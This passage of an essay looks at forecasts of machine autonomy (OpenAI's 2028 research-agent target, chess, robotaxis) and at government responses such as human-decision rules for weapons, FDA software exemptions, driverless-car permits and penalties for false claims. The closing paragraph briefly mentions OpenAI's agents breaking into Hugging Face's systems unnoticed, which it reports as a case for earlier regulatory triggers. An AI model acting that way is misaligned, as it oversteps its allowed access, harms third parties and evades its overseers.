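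Because the wording is loose, it makes sense to write two criteria. These are possible readings, not OpenAI's definitions:

- *Loose:* a person gives the system a research question that would take a skilled researcher several months. The system works on it without correction and, at least half the time, produces a result that outside specialists accept.
- *Strict:* such systems also choose most of their own questions and are in regular use at OpenAI, with people on call only for exceptions.

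The next step is to choose comparison cases. None matches well, so it is better to use several that differ from the target in different ways:

| Comparison case | Lateness ratio | Main difference from the 2028 target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | 1, by OpenAI's own marking | People direct the system and often step in |
| *AI 2027*'s figures for 2025 | 1.5 in the first grading | A scenario, mostly about test scores, money and computing power |
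| GM's driverless taxis | 2.5 on the loose test | A physical machine that can injure the public |
| A computer as world chess champion | 4.0 | A single game with fixed rules, and far slower computers |

This list has its own selection bias, because only events that happened have a final ratio. It leaves out Ford's robotaxis and Simon's machines for "any work", which would belong at the slow end.

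OpenAI allowed itself 29 months, from October 2025 to March 2028. Three of the ratios give these dates:

| Lateness ratio | Time from the announcement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 months | March 2028 |
| 1.5 | 43.5 months | Mid-2029 |
| 4 | 116 months | June 2035 |

The three dates illustrate how much a reader's expectation depends on the comparison they choose. A reader who thinks of chess will expect a wait of nearly ten years, while one who thinks of the intern will expect no wait beyond the target. The dates are not a forecast, and there is no reason to treat them as equally likely.

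The method also penalises careful forecasters most. If OpenAI had cautiously allowed ten years, a ratio of 4 would give 2065. The result also depends on the starting date, which should be the date of the first announcement. OpenAI repeated the 2028 target in September 2026, 18 months before the deadline. Counting from then, a ratio of 4 gives September 2032 instead of June 2035, even though the target is the same.

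Trend data can help a reader choose between the ratios. Suppose the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, the minimum that METR gave for Mythos Preview. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 1,024 hours by March 2028, or about six months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach only about 170 hours, or one month. The faster rate would be compatible with meeting the loose criterion on time, and the slower rate would suggest a delay.

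Neither would settle the question, because METR's tasks have clear goals and a way to score the result. The strict criterion requires a system to decide what is worth studying, and even a six-month time horizon on these tasks wouldn't show that it can.

OpenAI's own laboratory could provide more direct evidence. If the share of successful tasks in which people step in falls from over half to a few per cent, while the tasks grow from hours to weeks, the ratios near 1 become more plausible. They would also become more plausible if outside researchers began to accept agents' answers to open-ended questions, since they rejected both answers in the July case studies. If test scores keep rising but people step in as often as before, the driverless taxis become the better comparison. A pause in training for safety reasons could also delay reaching the target, so anyone checking the forecast should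 record it separately from a failure of the technology.

Finally, the reader should write down a probability for each criterion before the result is known. If someone gives the loose criterion 40% and the strict one 10%, and only the loose one is met by March 2028, their Brier score will be (0.36 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.185.

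## What governments did about the forecasts

Governments had to respond to forecasts of machine autonomy before anyone knew which would come true. Some paid for research to avoid falling behind a rival. Others required a person to make certain decisions, exempted software that a person could check, issued permits for driverless cars, or punished companies for overstating what their products did. These responses relied on the forecasts to very different degrees. Racing to match a rival's machine makes less sense if the rival never builds it, but a ban on false advertising is useful whether or not cars ever drive themselves.

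### Paying to keep up with Japan

Britain, the European Community and a group of American companies set up research programmes in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project within about three years of its announcement.

| Programme | Who paid | Budget | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvey (Britain) | Government £200 million, industry £150 million | £350 million | 1983 to 1988 |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | Half the Community, half the participants | About 1.5 billion ECU, the unit that preceded the euro | 1984 to 1988 |
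| MCC (United States) | Member companies | Roughly $50 million to $75 million a year at its height | 1983 to 2000 |

Alvey covered chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and better ways for people to use computers. Companies had to work with each other and with universities, and the government paid half their costs. In 1991 an official evaluation by researchers from Sussex and Manchester found that Alvey had built lasting links between companies and universities but had not made the British computer industry competitive. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind Japan's project, had bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and an important participant in Alvey.

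ESPRIT was renewed several times and lasted longer, until 1998. It also got companies to collaborate across borders, but it too failed to protect the computer makers it was meant to help. Philips, one of the 12 large companies that helped plan it, sold most of its computer business to DEC in 1991.

MCC was a private consortium in Austin, Texas, but Congress helped such ventures in 1984 by reducing the damages that joint research projects could face under competition law. Its boldest AI project was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense as rules, so that expert systems would stop failing on facts every child knows. In 1986 Lenat estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 years of one person's work. He moved Cyc to a separate company in the 1990s, and MCC's members voted to close the consortium in 2000. Cyc was still unfinished in 2017, when it had about 24.5 million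 rules and assertions, nearly 100 times Lenat's estimate.

All three programmes look poor as responses to a forecast, because the Japanese machines they were meant to match never reached the market. They look better as research spending, since they trained people and paid for work on chips and software that had little to do with Japan, though nobody knows what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. But governments and companies could have had those benefits without believing the forecast, and might then have chosen different projects.

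### Requiring a human decision

Congress set a condition for missile defences that the government might build, without judging whether computers could run them. Section 224 of a defence act of 4 December 1987, given in full in the notes to the U.S. Code, covers defences that attack a missile while its engines are burning (the boost phase) or while it is releasing its warheads (the post-boost phase). No federal agency may plan, fund or support a command system that lets such a defence open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

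The provision allows more autonomy than it seems to. A person has to make only the decision to start firing. After that, the computers could choose hundreds of targets, much as DARPA had envisaged in 1983. The provision doesn't define an "appropriate level", so the person could be the president or a duty officer. It also doesn't cover the later part of a warhead's flight. Still, it cost almost nothing and didn't depend on a forecast of when the technology would be ready.

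The rule had little practical effect for decades because the United States never built the system. The current U.S. Code summarises it under a new section number and records no repeal. A 2017 law on the same pages ordered the development of space-based interceptors for boost-phase defence, if Congress funded it. The government now plans a missile shield called Golden Dome, and Defense One (2025) reported that officials were considering using AI to help with its fire control. An AI director at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton said that AI could do many of the tasks without necessarily ending human oversight of firing.

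The difficulty is how little time there is to act. *The "Golden Dome"*, a paper for the American Physical Society, estimates that a boost-phase defence could not fire, even automatically, until 45 seconds after a solid-fuel missile began its boost. The defence would usually need at least 30 more seconds to establish that the missile was on an attack path. If it allowed only 30 seconds for assessment, it would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile and 40,000 to stop ten.

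A longer decision raises those numbers because it leaves each interceptor less time to reach its target. If an interceptor has 100 seconds to fly and a commander takes 20 seconds longer to decide, the interceptor can go only 80% as far and cover 64% of the area. The defence then needs 4,000 ÷ 0.64 = 6,250 interceptors for a single missile. The 100-second flight time is an assumption and the calculation ignores acceleration, but it shows why a government might satisfy the law with a very quick decision or one made before the attack.

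A Pentagon directive sets the rule for most other weapons. According to the Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon meets an exemption. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. It doesn't ban such weapons, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept that standard when it revised the directive in January 2023.

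One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. Supervision can mean little in such cases. In March 2003, before the directive existed, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A person made that decision, as a rule like the directive would require, but had little to go on besides the machine's own classification.

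The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced a memorandum of 5 June that ordered another update to the directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the update was due within 90 days and that the directive would then be reviewed every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued that the directive's definitions of levels of autonomy needed only an update.

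Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order, worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing or make it harder for commanders to use their judgement. Some senators wanted a law because a directive is only department policy and is easy to change. They introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) on 8 June. Another bill before the U.S. Senate (2026) would require a senior official to verify, before work on a prototype began, that the design left room for human judgement. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, makes the best case for a legal minimum. It argues that autonomy is most useful when communications fail or events move very fast, but that AI is also most fragile then and operators are most inclined to trust it too much.

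Congress has only stated a policy on AI and nuclear weapons. In Section 1638 of a December 2024 defence act, it declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the 1987 provision, the section doesn't prohibit any agency spending. It also leaves room for AI to analyse a suspected attack, so a president could still base the decision on an AI error.

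The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to civilian systems. Under Article 14, developers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. They don't have to approve every result, except in certain uses of biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match. Article 14 can therefore cover systems that only give advice as well as those that work unattended within limits.

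Article 14 hasn't started to apply, so nobody can judge its results yet. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

### Exempting software that a doctor can check

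The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the degree of autonomy to decide which medical programs to regulate. In a 1987 draft policy, it proposed to exempt many of them from its device rules if they allowed "competent human intervention" before they could affect a patient's health. A program like MYCIN, which recommended drugs, would not need FDA clearance because a doctor would decide whether to prescribe them. A program that directly controlled a drug pump would not be exempt.

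This rule suited the expert systems of the time. They mostly gave advice, they could list the rules behind it, and their users usually knew enough medicine to disagree. The FDA didn't have to predict when programs would be able to treat patients alone, because a program that worked without a doctor would automatically lose the exemption. The rule may also have encouraged companies to keep their products advisory, though they had other reasons to do so.

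The FDA revised the draft in 1989, never made it final, and withdrew it in 2005, having concluded that one policy could not cover the variety of medical software. Congress revived the idea in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients doesn't qualify.

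The new condition addresses a weakness in the old one, which is that a competent doctor may still be unable to check a particular output. When a program uses an if-then rule, the doctor can see that it assumed a penicillin allergy and correct it. But when a model combines hundreds of measurements into one risk score, the doctor can read a list of the measurements and still not know whether the score is right.

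In a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues (2021) used records from about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan to test a widely used program that warns staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two thirds of those who had sepsis. Human checking protects patients much better from bad advice than from missing advice, because staff can take the time to examine a patient after a false alarm but cannot review a warning the program never gave.

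In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Its guidance excluded software that gave a single specific diagnosis or treatment instead of several options, and software for urgent decisions, which leave a doctor little time to think. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this position, announcing that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against some programs that give one recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate and the doctor can still review the reasons for it. This is sensible for a textbook case, but the doctors who most need the program are the least able to notice when it is wrong, because that requires knowing whether only one option is appropriate.

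Software that works without a doctor must go through the FDA's ordinary review. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist interpreting them. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without. Its autonomy is limited, since it looks for only one disease and refers patients with a positive result to a specialist. The FDA's distinction has therefore worked quite well at both ends. The hardest products to classify are those in the middle, which officially advise a person who can't judge the advice.

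Programming now has the same problem. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a rule, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve any change to functions that affect safety or security. A careful reviewer could catch a lot, but would have little time for each change if they arrived as fast as Anthropic's Boris Cherny submitted his.

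### Permits and reports for driverless cars

States began to write rules for driverless cars while the cars were still experimental. Nevada passed the first such law in 2011, and California followed in 2012. California's motor-vehicle department (DMV) then created a series of permits. Companies could test with a driver from 2014 and without one from 2018, and they needed another permit to offer the cars to the public. These permits don't depend on forecasts. If no company is ready to remove the driver, the department has nothing to approve, so Ford's failure to deliver its 2021 fleet did the state almost no harm.

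Texas gave companies more freedom. Its 2017 law allowed driverless cars on the road without a special permit, but a later law required commercial operators to get authorisation starting in 2026. The figures for authorised Teslas in Texas come from this system. Both states ended up requiring permits, though Texas did so only when large fleets were about to arrive.

California also required companies to report disengagements, in which a test driver took over or the software handed back control. These reports became the best-known public measure of progress, but a bad one. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles, over about 1.45 million miles. Despite its worse rate, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public the next year, and Baidu never opened one in California.

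Six events are too few to support the comparison. If disengagements happen at random, a count of six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000, and Waymo's figure is well within that range. Companies also chose where to test and which takeovers to count. Cautious test drivers made a company's record look worse, which gave companies a reason to discourage caution. The requirement applied to testing, so the reports did not show how often cars needed help in commercial service.

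Tesla avoided most of this reporting. It told California that its customers' cars had driver assistance, which required no testing permit, and for several years it reported no autonomous test miles in the state. During those years, it sold the feature as "Full Self-Driving".

The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes since June 2021. Its first summary, a year later, listed 392 crashes involving cars with driver assistance, 273 of which involved Teslas. NHTSA warned against using these counts to compare companies, because it did not know how far each company's cars had driven. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla learned of crashes that another carmaker might have missed.

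A reporting rule also relies on companies to describe their own failures accurately. After a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. California's power over permits proved more useful than the report. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways within days of Waymo cars making mistakes at roadworks.

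### Policing what companies claim

American authorities can also act against false claims about how autonomous a product is. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers. In its first cases of AI washing, in March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Those cases concerned whether the firms used AI in the way they advertised. Three others were more directly about autonomy:

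| Company and authority | What the company claimed | What the authority found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto Automation (SEC) | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People had to step in on the vast majority of orders | Order in January 2025, with no fine |
| DoNotPay (FTC) | Its "robot lawyer" could do the work of a human one | The company had not tested whether its output was as good as a lawyer's | $193,000 and a notice to customers, final in 2025 |
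| Tesla (California DMV) | Its cars had "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" | The names misled buyers, because a driver had to supervise | Tesla changed its marketing and kept its licences in February 2026 |

The Tesla case took the longest. The DMV filed its complaint in July 2022, nearly six years after Tesla had announced that its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving" in 2024. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. It could have suspended Tesla's state sales licence for 30 days, but gave the company time to comply first. Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and went to court to overturn the finding.

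These penalties are small compared with what the claims were worth. DoNotPay paid less than a new lawyer earns in a year at many American law firms, and Presto, which was short of money, paid nothing. The criminal charges against Nate's founder are a stronger deterrent, since fraud can lead to prison. Orders can also be reversed. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its own order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, saying it unduly burdened innovation.

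Enforcement mostly concerns claims about the present, such as "our system takes orders without staff", which are true or false when a company makes them. A start-up that describes a call centre as AI, for example, risks prosecution. Forecasts such as "our cars will drive themselves next year" are much harder to punish because they can be honest and still turn out wrong. A federal law of 1995 also shields many forecasts by listed companies from investors' lawsuits if the company includes meaningful warnings. The law doesn't prevent the SEC from acting, but it helps explain why an executive can miss the same target year after year without legal consequences.

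### Acting too early and waiting too long

A government can err by acting on a forecast that fails, as Britain did when it tried to compete with Japan's computer project, or by waiting for proof of one that comes true. How to weigh these risks depends on how likely the forecast is and how much harm each mistake would do.

Call the probability *p*, the cost of acting on a forecast that fails *a*, and the cost of waiting for one that comes true *w*. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *w* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which is the same as:

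*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *w*)

Suppose an unnecessary safety rule would cost an industry $20 million, and the lack of a necessary one would cause $180 million of harm. The government should adopt the rule if it thinks the forecast has more than a 10% chance of being right. If an unnecessary research race would cost $300 million and losing a necessary one would cost the same, the threshold is 50%. Someone who gives the forecast a 20% chance can therefore reasonably support the rule and oppose the race.

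The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, which often isn't true. Alvey, for example, would not have saved ICL even if Japan's project had succeeded. The formula also treats the choice as all or nothing, but a temporary permit, or a rule that applies only once someone builds the machine, makes the first mistake much less harmful.

The Pentagon has recently become more concerned about delay. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September 2026 order on counter-drone defences that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. When tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give temporary or conditional approval while they finish the paperwork.

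The order corrects a real bias, since officials may lose their careers for approving a dangerous weapon but usually face no consequences for delaying a useful one. But it requires a signed explanation only for refusals, which could create the opposite bias. Gallego's warning about hurried testing applies here too, though a system that shoots down drones is easier to test than a shield against nuclear missiles, because the army can fly as many drones at it as needed.

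### Dates and triggers

Some of these policies depend on a date, and others on something that a company or agency does.

| Policy | What brings it into effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned | The year 2015 | The year arrived without the vehicles |
| EU duties on human oversight | Dates in 2027 and 2028 | Lawmakers have already postponed them once |
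| California's driverless permits | A company wants to remove the driver | A company can call its system driver assistance |
| FDA review of medical software | The software no longer leaves a professional able to check it | Someone has to decide whether the professional really can |
| The 1987 missile-defence provision | An agency plans or funds a system that could open fire | The "appropriate level" of authority is undefined |

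Government deadlines work best for things a government controls, such as opening an office, and less well for technical advances, such as a vehicle that can recognise a ditch. The Pentagon's latest plans contain both kinds of deadline. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a path to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The Army then told its staff to speed up the introduction of autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and supply boats by the 2028 fiscal year, which ends in September 2028. The command may well open on time, particularly as its planners now have a series of short deadlines (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The date for the vehicles is a forecast of deployment, and the Pentagon's earlier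 dates for such machines were far too early.

The people in charge of the project seem aware of the difference. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their letter of 19 October, in which they promise that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems get more money. That would be a clear improvement on the rehearsed demonstrations of DARPA's land vehicle in the 1980s. But the letter gave no date for operational testing to start. If the tests come late, the Army will be under pressure to accept whatever is ready by the 2028 deadline.

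Triggers avoid guessing a year, but somebody has to notice when one has been reached. California could see whether a taxi had a driver, but an agent inside a company's computers is much harder to observe. OpenAI, for example, was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack. A rule that applied only after a model had broken into another company's systems would have come too late for Hugging Face. To prevent that kind of harm, a government would have to set the trigger at an earlier sign, such as success in a supervised test, and accept that the rule will sometimes restrict a system that would have done no damage.
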